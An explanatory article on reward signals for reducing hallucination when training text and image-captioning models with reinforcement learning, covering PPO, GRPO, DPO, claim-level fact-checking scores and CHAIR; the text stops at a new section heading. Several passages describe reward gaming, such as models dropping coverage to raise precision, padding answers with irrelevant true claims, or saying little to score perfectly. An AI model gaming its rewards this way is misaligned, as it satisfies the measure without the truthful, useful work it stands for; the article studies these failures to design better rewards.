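# Hallucination rewards for training text generators by reinforcement learning, and how models game them

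## What a hallucination reward is and how it trains a text generator

A hallucination reward is a numerical score for generated text that is lower when the text contains false or unsupported statements. Developers use these scores to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, and vision-language models, which take images as well as text and can describe the images. Both kinds of model write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many texts, a scoring program rates them, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-rated texts more likely.

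Developers already used this procedure to train chatbots to follow instructions, using a score that represents human preference, and to solve mathematics problems, using one that represents a correct final answer. Truth is harder to score than either because, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, no automatic method reliably checks the facts in a long answer, and human checking is slow and expensive.

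### Two kinds of hallucination

Researchers first applied the word "hallucination" to text that departs from a given source, such as a summary with a detail that isn't in the article. They later extended it to factual errors in general, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) recount in *HalluWorld*. Both senses are still in use. For example, *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a University of Hong Kong evaluation of 37 models, counts outputs that contradict reality as well as outputs that deviate from their context. When the source is an image, a caption that mentions a snowboarder contains a hallucination if the image shows only a skier on a slope.

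A text can contain one kind of hallucination without the other. If an article gives the wrong year for a treaty, a summary that repeats the year is faithful to the source but false, while one that corrects it is true but unsupported by the source. Whoever builds the reward therefore has to decide what evidence to give the verifier, the program or model that judges whether evidence supports a claim. Liu and colleagues cover both kinds with one definition that has three parts: a reference world (the facts that count), a view function (what the model can observe) and a conflict policy (which source wins when two disagree). In the treaty example, the conflict policy determines which summary counts as a hallucination, and a reward that leaves it unstated will punish some correct summaries.

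### Generation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs a formal account of what the learner observes, does and earns. The usual one is the Markov decision process, a description of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, set it up for captions like this:

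1. **State.** An episode starts with an image $Z$ and an instruction $x_0,\dots,x_m$, for example a request for a detailed description. At step $t$ the state also holds the tokens written so far: $S_t=(Z,x_0,\dots,x_m,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})$.
2. **Action.** The policy, which is the text generator seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, draws one token $a_t$ from a vocabulary of 32,000.
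3. **Transition.** The new token joins the end of the state. Chance plays no part here; all of it lies in the draw.
4. **End.** The episode stops when the policy writes a stop token or reaches a length limit.
5. **Reward.** A function $R$ returns a number after each token. It may be zero everywhere except at one of them.

Training then looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximize the expected sum of rewards:

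$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,R(S_t,a_t,C)\right]$$

The expectation is over dataset images and the captions the policy generates for them. $T$ is the position of the last token, $C$ is a human reference caption where one exists, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, here 0.99, that makes later rewards count slightly less.

Nothing in this setup fixes where the reward falls. Nguyen and colleagues pay it at the last token only, because their score needs the whole caption. The score combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the objects in the caption that the image really contains. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of the image's objects that the caption names. With $\hat O$ for the caption's objects and $O$ for the image's:

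$$\text{precision}=\frac{|\hat O\cap O|}{|\hat O|},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{|\hat O\cap O|}{|O|}$$

If a photo shows a person, skis, a backpack and a dog, a caption that names a person, skis and a snowboard has a precision of 2/3 and a coverage of 2/4. For text without an image, claims replace objects. A claim is a minimal statement that someone can check as true or false by itself. Precision is easy to adapt to claims, but coverage is not, because nobody has a complete list of the facts that a good answer to an open question should contain.

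As a side effect, the discount gives a higher value to the shorter of two equally good captions. Because the whole reward comes at the end, the objective multiplies a caption's score by $\gamma^{T}$, so a 50-token caption keeps about 61% of its score and a 100-token caption about 37%. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes this effect.

### From a score to an update

A raw score makes a poor training signal. If every caption scores between 0.5 and 0.9, updates proportional to the score raise the probability of all of them, and the bad ones rise only slightly less than the good ones. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better or worse than expected a token or response did. The two most common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

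Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value network, to predict from a half-finished text how much reward is still to come. In its simplest form the advantage of a token is the reward that actually followed, minus that prediction:

$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}R_i-V(S_t)$$

A positive advantage $A_t$ makes the token more likely in that state, and a negative one makes it less likely. PPO also clips the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio rises above $1+\epsilon$ for a positive advantage, or falls below $1-\epsilon$ for a negative one, moving it further in that direction doesn't increase the objective, so a single caption that scores high by chance cannot change the policy much.

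The value estimate helps with credit assignment, which means deciding which tokens become more or less likely because of a given score. Suppose the value network predicts 0.8 after "A skier descends a slope" and 0.5 once the caption continues with "while a snowboarder". The drop of 0.3 is assigned to the words that caused it, even though the reward arrives only at the end. Nguyen and colleagues use a version of the advantage based on such changes, so its quality depends on how well the value network detects problems in unfinished text. The value network is usually as large as the policy. To save memory, they froze a single vision-language model, InstructBLIP, and used it for both, training only a small output layer for the value and a learned prefix of 20 artificial tokens for the policy. Together, the trained parts make up roughly 0.01% of the model's weights.

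Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does away with the value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average as the expectation. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, write the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$ as

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Four responses with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Chen and colleagues use a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, which would give +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2. If all four responses get the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Plain GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a true sentence in a response with a negative advantage becomes less likely along with the false ones.

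Both algorithms usually come with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's token probabilities away from those of the starting model:

$$\hat R_t=R_t-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid S_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid S_t)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during training to hold the divergence near 0.05. They warn that without the penalty, captions can decay into bare lists of objects, which an object-counting score cannot penalize. The penalty also gives feedback at every token, whereas their object score comes once per caption. But this feedback doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a false sentence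 of a kind the starting model often writes incurs no penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from a fixed set of response pairs, a better one $y_c$ and a worse one $y_r$ for each prompt $x$, and minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may stray from the starting model. PPO and GRPO score text that the current policy has just written, whereas DPO learns from pairs that someone ranked beforehand.

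### Why a general reward for good answers falls short

Rewarding a text generator for helpfulness can make it produce more false statements, even though people prefer true answers to false ones, other things being equal. Lin, Gao and colleagues reported this effect in *FLAME* (2024). They first fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers. Then they ran DPO on pairs of responses that the model itself had ranked by how well each followed its instruction. The resulting model beat its predecessor in 73% of head-to-head comparisons on general requests, but it made more errors when writing biographies. The biographies were 22% longer, and the average number of correct facts in each rose from 21.1 to 24.6, while the average number of errors rose from 26.8 to 35.0.

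So about 70% of the added facts were false, compared with 56% of the facts in the shorter biographies. Presumably a model's first statements about a person are its best-supported ones, and making the biography longer adds weaker ones. The share of correct facts rose on one other set of factual questions and fell slightly on another, but errors per answer rose on both.

Ranking the pairs by factual accuracy alone gave fewer errors than the ordinary reward but made the model less helpful. Biographies contained 23.9 errors but only 19.8 correct facts, and the model won just 41% of comparisons against the helpfulness-trained version. Using both kinds of pairs together gave 30.3 errors and 23.7 correct facts with no loss of helpfulness. This was better than the ordinary reward, but the model still made more errors than it did with no preference training.

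In a smaller experiment in the same work, Lin and colleagues took biographies written by a Llama-2 7B that could look things up, and used them as the preferred examples for training the same model without lookup. These examples were more accurate than anything the model wrote unaided, but errors rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. When they instead ranked the model's own biographies by accuracy, errors fell slightly, from 21.8 to 20.7, and correct facts rose. They attribute the rise in errors to the model imitating facts it never learned, which teaches it to state unfamiliar things with confidence. If they are right, that is a good reason to score the model's own output for truth, as a hallucination reward does.

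### Reasoning models, then and now

Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, made the need for hallucination rewards look more urgent. Chen and colleagues tested two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. Their hallucination rates were on average 10 and 13 percentage points higher, respectively, than those of their non-reasoning counterparts. Li and Ng compared six pairs of models on three benchmarks and also found more hallucination in the reasoning models. However, in four of the six pairs, the reasoning model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output and had no large-scale reinforcement learning of its own, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning itself caused the increase.

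The best-known figures come from OpenAI (2025), in the safety report for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI measured hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, against 16% for the earlier o1. Since o1 is also a reasoning model, this comparison between generations gives little evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. Accuracy was also higher for o3, at 59% against 47% for o1. If both rates count all the questions, o3 attempted 92% of them and o1 only 63%. Of the 29-point difference, 12 points were right answers and 17 were wrong ones. OpenAI commented that o3 makes more claims overall, which looks much like what happened to the biographies in FLAME.

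Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics does this because the rewards covered mathematics and code but not facts. Li and Ng offer a more detailed account, based on a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If the model finds the right answer with probability $p$, the variance of its updates relative to their squared mean is $(1-p)/p$, which is 1 when $p = 0.5$ and 99 when $p = 0.01$. A model that always gives the same wrong answer always earns 0, so the updates never change it. This explains why training can be noisy or get stuck, but it does not show that the noise causes the model to invent facts. However, when Li and Ng read 200 of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to questions its counterpart got right, they found that most errors began in a faulty reasoning step.

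As a general rule the finding no longer holds. Already in August 2025, according to iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT-5 shows fewer hallucinations but still makes mistakes*, OpenAI reported a rate of 4.5% for GPT-5's reasoning version with web browsing and 9.6% for its fast version. Those are separate models, so the cleaner evidence comes from tests that change only the amount of reasoning within one model:

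| Model and test | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, simulated rooms (Liu and colleagues) | 4.8% | 4.8–5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, simulated rooms (Liu and colleagues) | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulated rooms (Liu and colleagues) | 7.2% | 7.7–8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, meanings of invented terms (Jung and Gonen) | 54.8% | 41.0% |

The first three rows concern objects and events in small artificial worlds, not facts about the real one. The near-ties also hide changes in opposite directions. With reasoning on, Opus 4.6 made fewer mistakes about what was in plain view (1.7%, down from 3.7%) but more about what an action would cause (25.2%, up from 20.1%). The last row is from *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which asked models about more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names. *PhantomBench* reports higher rates for reasoning models as a group, but its groups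 mix model families, and one of the worst performers, Gemma 3 12B, is a non-reasoning model that explained 87% of the invented terms it was given. The figures for GPT-OSS-20B also leave out runs that never reached an answer.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the effect of reasoning on hallucination as disputed. One plausible explanation it reports is that fine-tuning on examples followed by reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, while either step alone tends to increase it. The training method probably matters more than the reasoning.

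Current standings also show how much a hallucination rate depends on its definition. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 benchmark of factual recall, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, so a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads on accuracy with 79%, and its net score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% of questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. LFM3-1.7B, which judging by its name has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate at 8%.

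### Reward gaming

A training run with that rate as its reward could end up with just such a model. Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the measured reward without the improvement it stands for. It requires no intent on the model's part, since the updates make whatever scored well more frequent. Take the photo of the person, skis, backpack and dog again, with precision as the only reward:

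- "A person on skis with a dog and a snowboard": reward 0.75, coverage 0.75.
- "A person": reward 1.00, coverage 0.25.

Nguyen and colleagues saw coverage collapse in this way when they trained on precision alone. Rewarding detail as well prevents this, but a model can still game the reward in other ways. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that answers every question with the same long, accurate Wikipedia article, which would score very well on both precision and detail but be useless.

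## Scoring each fragment for factual correctness

To calculate the precision of a written answer, a program needs a list of the claims in it and a verdict on each one. Most factuality rewards follow the same procedure:

1. Choose the unit that receives a verdict: a token, a span (a run of neighbouring words), a claim, a sentence or the whole response.
2. Extract the claims and rewrite each so that it makes sense on its own.
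3. Find evidence, either in a document that came with the question or through a search.
4. Judge each claim against the evidence.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Suppose a model answers a question about an invented bridge with these four sentences: "The Velmar Bridge opened in 1931. It carries two railway tracks over the river Osk. Clara Voss, who designed it, also built the lighthouse at Port Senn. It is the loveliest bridge in the country." The only evidence is an encyclopedia entry on the bridge. Steps 2 to 4 could then give:

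| Claim | Encyclopedia entry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Velmar Bridge opened in 1931. | gives 1934 | contradicted |
| The Velmar Bridge carries two railway tracks. | agrees | supported |
| The Velmar Bridge crosses the river Osk. | agrees | supported |
| Clara Voss designed the Velmar Bridge. | agrees | supported |
| Clara Voss built the lighthouse at Port Senn. | no mention | unsupported |

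The extractor has replaced "it" with the name of the bridge, because a search engine can't identify what "it" refers to from the claim alone. It has also left out the fourth sentence, which is an opinion. Some extractors keep opinions, which affects the score.

### Choosing the unit

The simplest unit to score is the whole response. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a verifier to check only whether retrieved documents contradict any part of the response. This avoids claim extraction and its errors, and runs two to four times as fast as VeriScore, a widely used method that checks each claim separately.

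A single verdict on a whole response doesn't show where an error is, and a verifier that reads the whole response at once can easily overlook one. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several prompts for judging answers that should be based on a supplied document. GPT-4o passed 94% of the flawed responses when it gave one verdict per response, but only 32% when it labelled every sentence. Labelling every sentence also raised the share of good responses it rejected from 1% to 17%. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current models may miss fewer errors.

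Sentences are easy to separate, and a verdict on a sentence applies to a specific place in the text. But many sentences are only partly right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. In the third sentence about the bridge, for example, a single verdict would penalize the correct claim about the designer along with the undocumented claim about the lighthouse.

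Claims solve this problem, and each can also serve as a search query, which is probably why most rewards use them. But there is no natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) uses the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". An extractor could split this into one claim per state, or go further and add "California exists". The number of claims affects the score, which is the share of claims that are supported. If an extractor made four supported claims instead of two from the second sentence about the bridge, the score would rise from 3/5 to 5/7 with no change to the text.

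Smaller claims are not reliably easier to check, either. According to earlier work reviewed in *CREDENCE* (2026), the best claim size depends on the verifier. Some statements also lose their main meaning when split. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A verifier could confirm both the victory and the reputation without checking whether the victory strengthened the reputation.

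Scoring spans or tokens locates an error most precisely. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.8% of the tokens were hallucinated in an average response to financial questions by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, so a penalty on a longer stretch of text falls mostly on correct text. Its verifier first checks claims, which are spans of the response, and then marks only the tokens that make a claim false. If the figure in "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" is wrong, the verifier marks "11.4%" and treats the other words as neutral. If it cannot isolate the error, it marks the whole claim.

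Mapping a false claim to the tokens that make it false works for the wrong opening year, but in the lighthouse claim the mistake could be the builder, the verb or the place. A token is also never true or false by itself, so its label has to come from the claim's verdict. Token labels therefore inherit every error in the claim verdicts and add the errors of the mapping. Spans have a milder version of this problem, because a span keeps its pronouns and the verifier has to read it in context.

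A method can judge one unit of text and train on another. BALTO judges claims and trains on tokens. Chen and colleagues' reward for factual reasoning, introduced in the previous section, also judges claims but gives the whole response one score.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Current rewards build on three methods that were first developed to evaluate models. The oldest is FActScore, which Min and colleagues designed for biographies. A language model breaks a biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. For each fact, a search program fetches passages from Wikipedia, and a model uses them to judge whether the fact is true or false. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over all responses except refusals. When people checked the facts instead, ChatGPT scored 58% and its predecessor InstructGPT 42%.

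The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but many texts don't. Relying on a single article also causes mistakes. A human checker rejected the true statement that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*, a Romanian newspaper, apparently because Wikipedia mentions this in its article on the newspaper but not in its article on Arbore.

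SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can check answers on any topic. A model rewrites vague references in the claims, such as "he", so that the search can find the right subject. A further step discards claims that seem irrelevant to the question. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the original setup as GPT-3.5 with Serper, a service that returns Google results. To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) went back to Wikipedia. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones, so the choice of source seems to matter little for subjects that an encyclopedia covers.

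FActScore and SAFE are both designed to extract everything, including opinions. They would probably extract "The Velmar Bridge is the loveliest bridge in the country" from the answer about the bridge, find no support for it, and lower the share of supported claims from 3/5 to 3/6. Training on such a score discourages a model from giving opinions, advice and examples, even when the user asked for them.

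VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as describing a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor processes the response one sentence at a time. It is also given the question, up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence, so it can resolve pronouns during extraction and doesn't need SAFE's extra steps. It extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from short stories and 2.3 from continuations of non-fiction books. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and the verifier checks the claim against the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

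Three raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. They were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is also what VeriScore's prompt asks for, so the result confirms that the prompt works but not that the final scores are more accurate. A more serious problem for SAFE is its relevance check, which discarded 11% of 211 claims in a small test. More than half of the discarded claims were relevant, and a reward with this filter would ignore any errors in them. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main metric.

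In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) made early use of FActScore as a training signal, in a method they called FactTune. They sampled ten biographies per person from a Llama model, scored them all, and ran DPO on every pair with different scores. This automated the ranking, whereas human checkers had cost about $2,000 for 505 biographies. The tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 had a 53% lower error rate in biographies than Meta's own chat version. The evaluation also used the FActScore procedure, so some of the gain could reflect that procedure's quirks.

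Tian and colleagues also tried scoring without outside evidence. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from the model and gave the claim a higher score the more the answers agreed. This method also reduced errors, but less than FActScore did, and it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

### Making the check fast enough for training

PPO and GRPO, unlike DPO, need scores for new responses at every training step, and the original VeriScore is far too slow for that. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report that an average response, with 14 sentences and 23 claims, requires 14 calls to the extractor, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier, which take about 100 seconds in total. At that rate, scoring eight responses to each of 32 prompts, one after another, would take about seven hours per training step.

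Chen and colleagues cut VeriScore's running time from about two minutes per response to under five seconds while keeping its method. Their version sends all the sentences of a response to the extractor in one batch and all the claims to the verifier in another. It also starts each search without waiting for the previous one to finish, and it spreads the work over several copies of Llama-3.3-70B. Because these steps run in parallel, the number of searches and model calls per response stays about the same, and presumably so does the cost. For the final evaluation they used the original VeriScore, partly to check that the policy hadn't just adapted to the training version.

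Other methods reduce the work of scoring. Rajendhran and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and judge all the claims in a single pass, with whole sentences as search queries. The model is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, and its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80. Chen, Asai and colleagues collect the evidence before training starts. For each prompt they save up to ten web pages, which they find by searching for a reference answer. The verifier therefore cannot refute a false statement on a side topic that none of the saved pages covers.

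Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, score claims without looking up evidence while training the generator. Beforehand, they sample eight answers per question from the starting model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and use the supported and refuted claims to train a small reward model. This model gives any new claim a score between 0 and 1. It can't look anything up, so its score for an unfamiliar claim is an educated guess.

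### A supplied document or an open question

When the question comes with a document, the verifier already has its evidence. This is the setting of FACTS Grounding, whose documents run to 32,000 tokens and whose instructions tell the model to use nothing else. One of the judging prompts that Jacovi and colleagues published gives every sentence one of four labels:

- supported, if the document implies the sentence;
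- unsupported, if it doesn't;
- contradictory, if the document shows the sentence to be false;
- needs no support, for greetings, questions, opinions and disclaimers.

The prompt forbids the judge from using its own knowledge except for trivial matters, so the claim that Clara Voss built the lighthouse would still count as unsupported even if it were true. This is the right rule for a summary, where the reader wants to know what is in the document, but it would be a poor one for general questions. The labels also depend on the judge. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept the benchmark's prompts but updated the judge models, so a model's score can differ between the old and new versions even if the model hasn't changed.

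Evidence for open questions comes from a search, which may find nothing on a claim whether it is true or false. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with their search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore groups them with the undecided claims as "unsupported". In this sample, the search results had not contradicted 135 of the 144 claims with that label. Further searching on 15 of the undecided claims confirmed one and weakly contradicted another. A reward that treats "unsupported" as "false" therefore penalizes many statements only because evidence for them is hard to find, and may push the policy towards claims that web snippets repeat.

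There are several ways to handle claims that the available evidence can't settle. Li, Wang and colleagues keep three labels and leave the undecided claims out of their training data. Chen, Asai and colleagues penalize only contradictions, which avoids penalizing obscure truths but also lets through any invention that the saved pages don't address. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, make sure that relevant evidence exists by having a model write new, open-ended questions about search results that came with an older set of trivia questions. During training, the verifier has access to these search results, but the policy doesn't.

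The search can also fail without anyone noticing. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined KnowRL, a reward whose factuality term looks up Wikipedia pages by title. Free-form questions have no page title to look up, so the term gave no signal on them. Before training, it is worth logging how often the search returns anything useful.

### Combining the verdicts

Let $T$ be the number of claims in a response and $F$ the number that the evidence supports. The most common score is the share supported, $F/T$. Chen and colleagues use $F/(T+1)$ as one part of their reward. The added 1 avoids division by zero when a response makes no claims. It also slightly favours longer answers, since a response with a single supported claim scores 1/2 and one with nine supported claims scores 9/10.

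SAFE and VeriScore combine the share with a measure of quantity:

$$P=\frac{F}{T},\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{F}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for quantity, and the score is 0 if $F$ is 0. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models it compares. The choice of $K$ has a large effect on the score. In the SAFE results that *HalluLens* reports, GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 with $K=64$ and 66.4 with $K=178$. In the version of the formula that Rajendhran and colleagues give, $R$ counts all claims, not just supported ones, so false claims also count toward $K$.

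An all-or-nothing score is 1 for a flawless response and 0 for any other. Wang and colleagues give a 1 if the reference supports every claim in the response, while Chen, Asai and colleagues give a 1 if the documents contradict nothing in it.

A count-based penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each unsupported claim, so it is proportional to $T-F$. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, calls a penalty of $-(T-F)/T$ "count-based", but dividing by $T$ makes it a rate. This penalty equals the share of claims supported minus 1, and GRPO subtracts the group average, so the penalty and the share produce identical advantages. *Baichuan-M3* presents the penalty as a naive starting point that models can game. Its own reward weights the claims so that redundant ones distort the score less, and adjusts the penalty according to how well the response did its medical task.

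The next table applies these rules to the answer about the bridge, with $K=4$. The second column of scores is for the same answer with the correct opening year, and the third is for the original answer followed by five more true claims.

| Rule | Original answer | Year corrected | Five true claims added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share supported, $F/T$ | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $F/(T+1)$ | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
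| $F_1@4$ | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 if every claim is supported | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if nothing is contradicted | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 per unsupported claim | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| −(share unsupported) | −0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Adding five true claims increases the reward at least as much as correcting the error under every rule that divides by the number of claims, and more under $F/(T+1)$. The added claims don't need to be about the bridge. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found true but irrelevant filler in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that produces them. The all-or-nothing rules and the plain count don't reward padding, but a model can get the best possible score under them by saying very little. An answer without any claims needs its own rule. VeriScore gives it 0, whereas Wang and colleagues count it as fully correct in their evaluation.

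Chen, Asai and colleagues compared their all-or-nothing reward with VeriScore by training Qwen3-8B on each. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with their reward and to 40.6% with VeriScore. Answer quality differed much more. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges how well answers meet general requests, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with their reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore.

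This may not be due to the all-or-nothing rule alone, because their reward also skips claim extraction and penalizes only contradictions. They tested some of these changes separately. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5 still lowered the quality of answers, and so did rewarding the share of claims that nothing contradicted. They conclude that judging the response as a whole and giving a binary score work together. But a threshold of 0.5 is much more lenient than requiring every claim to pass, so the experiment doesn't show how a strict all-or-nothing rule over separate claims would have performed.

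### Scoring the reasoning or only the answer

The intermediate steps of a reasoning model also contain claims, but Chen and colleagues score only the answer, as do Li, Wang and colleagues. This takes less computation and leaves the model free to consider an idea and reject it. However, most of the errors that Li and Ng traced in DeepSeek-R1's output began in a faulty reasoning step, which a reward for the answer affects only indirectly.

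Wang and colleagues compared checking every claim in the reasoning, checking only the answer, and checking a summary of the reasoning that the model writes afterwards. Checking every claim in the reasoning helped on FACTS Grounding, where a document is available, but hurt on LongFact, a set of open-ended questions that call for long answers. They suggest that the verifier may have treated tentative steps as final claims. If a model writes "Perhaps it opened in 1931. No, that was the other bridge", an extractor that works sentence by sentence could record a false claim about 1931, and the model would lose reward for correcting itself. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

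They chose the summary for their main experiments because its results were more balanced. Their final results, for two small models on three benchmarks, are mixed. Checking only the answer gave more fully correct responses in four of the six comparisons, while checking the summary gave a higher share of correct claims in four of the six. The largest gap was for Qwen3-4B on biographies, where 76% of the claims were correct with the summary and 52% without it. For the other model, MiMo-7B, the biography figures were 27% with the summary and 33% without it. Since neither option is consistently better, scoring only the answer is a reasonable default because it takes less work.

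## Scoring each fragment against an image

The verifier has to examine the image to check most of the claims in a caption, because a web search can't settle them. For example, no website records whether the dog in someone's holiday photo is standing or lying down. The verifier also has to judge each fragment's visual relevance, which is how far it describes what the image shows, because a statement can be true but unrelated to the picture.

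"Dogs descend from wolves" is true, but the photo of the person, skis, backpack and dog doesn't show it. Conversely, if a sign beside the slope gives the wrong opening year for the resort, a caption that repeats it matches the image but is false, like the summary that repeats an article's wrong date. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar distinction between "modality-conflicting" and "fact-conflicting" hallucinations. The sentence about wolves fits neither category because it doesn't contradict the photo or the facts, so a scorer that only checks for conflicts won't penalize it.

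Claims about an image concern objects ("a dog"), attributes ("a brown dog") or relations ("a dog to the left of the skier"). Scorers differ in which of these they cover, and relations tend to be the hardest to score.

### Matching named objects to a list

The oldest scorer still in wide use is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, designed for photos from MSCOCO. This collection comes with human captions and with labels for 80 kinds of object. CHAIR works in four steps:

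1. Split the caption into words and make plurals singular.
2. Use a list of synonyms to map words to the 80 categories, for example "player" to "person". Compounds such as "hot dog" get special treatment, so that they don't count as a dog.
3. List the objects in the image, using both the labels and the human captions.
4. Count every category that the caption names and the list lacks as hallucinated.

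Step 3 needs both the object labels and the captions people wrote. The labels include "dining table" but have nothing for a coffee table, which people also call a "table". People also leave many objects out of their captions. Rohrbach and colleagues got hallucination rates that were too high when they used either source alone.

CHAIR has two variants, one for objects and one for sentences:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{|\text{hallucinated objects}|}{|\text{all objects mentioned}|},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{|\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}|}{|\text{all sentences}|}$$

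If a one-sentence caption names a person, skis and a snowboard, and one of the three is not in the image, its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3, which is 1 minus its precision, and its $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. For long captions, Nguyen and colleagues calculate $\text{CHAIR}_s$ over whole captions, so a caption with one wrong object out of twenty scores the same as one with nothing right. $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is a more informative reward, but like precision, it doesn't penalize a caption for leaving objects out, so they train on their Object Consistency Score, which combines precision and coverage.

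CHAIR is fast and gives the same result every time, but it misses many hallucinations. An invented chairlift has no effect on the score, because chairlifts are not among the 80 categories. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) describes how the synonym list maps "puppy", "chihuahua" and "poodle" all to "dog", so a caption that calls a poodle a chihuahua passes. CHAIR also ignores attributes and relations, so "A blue dog carries the person" would get a perfect score for the ski photo.

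Rohrbach and colleagues developed CHAIR because the usual caption scores, which measure similarity to human captions, didn't penalize hallucinations enough. When a captioning model called TopDown was trained with reinforcement learning to maximize CIDEr, one of these scores, its CIDEr rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with a hallucinated object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. Another model they tested improved slightly on both measures, though.

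### Comparing the image with one drawn from the caption

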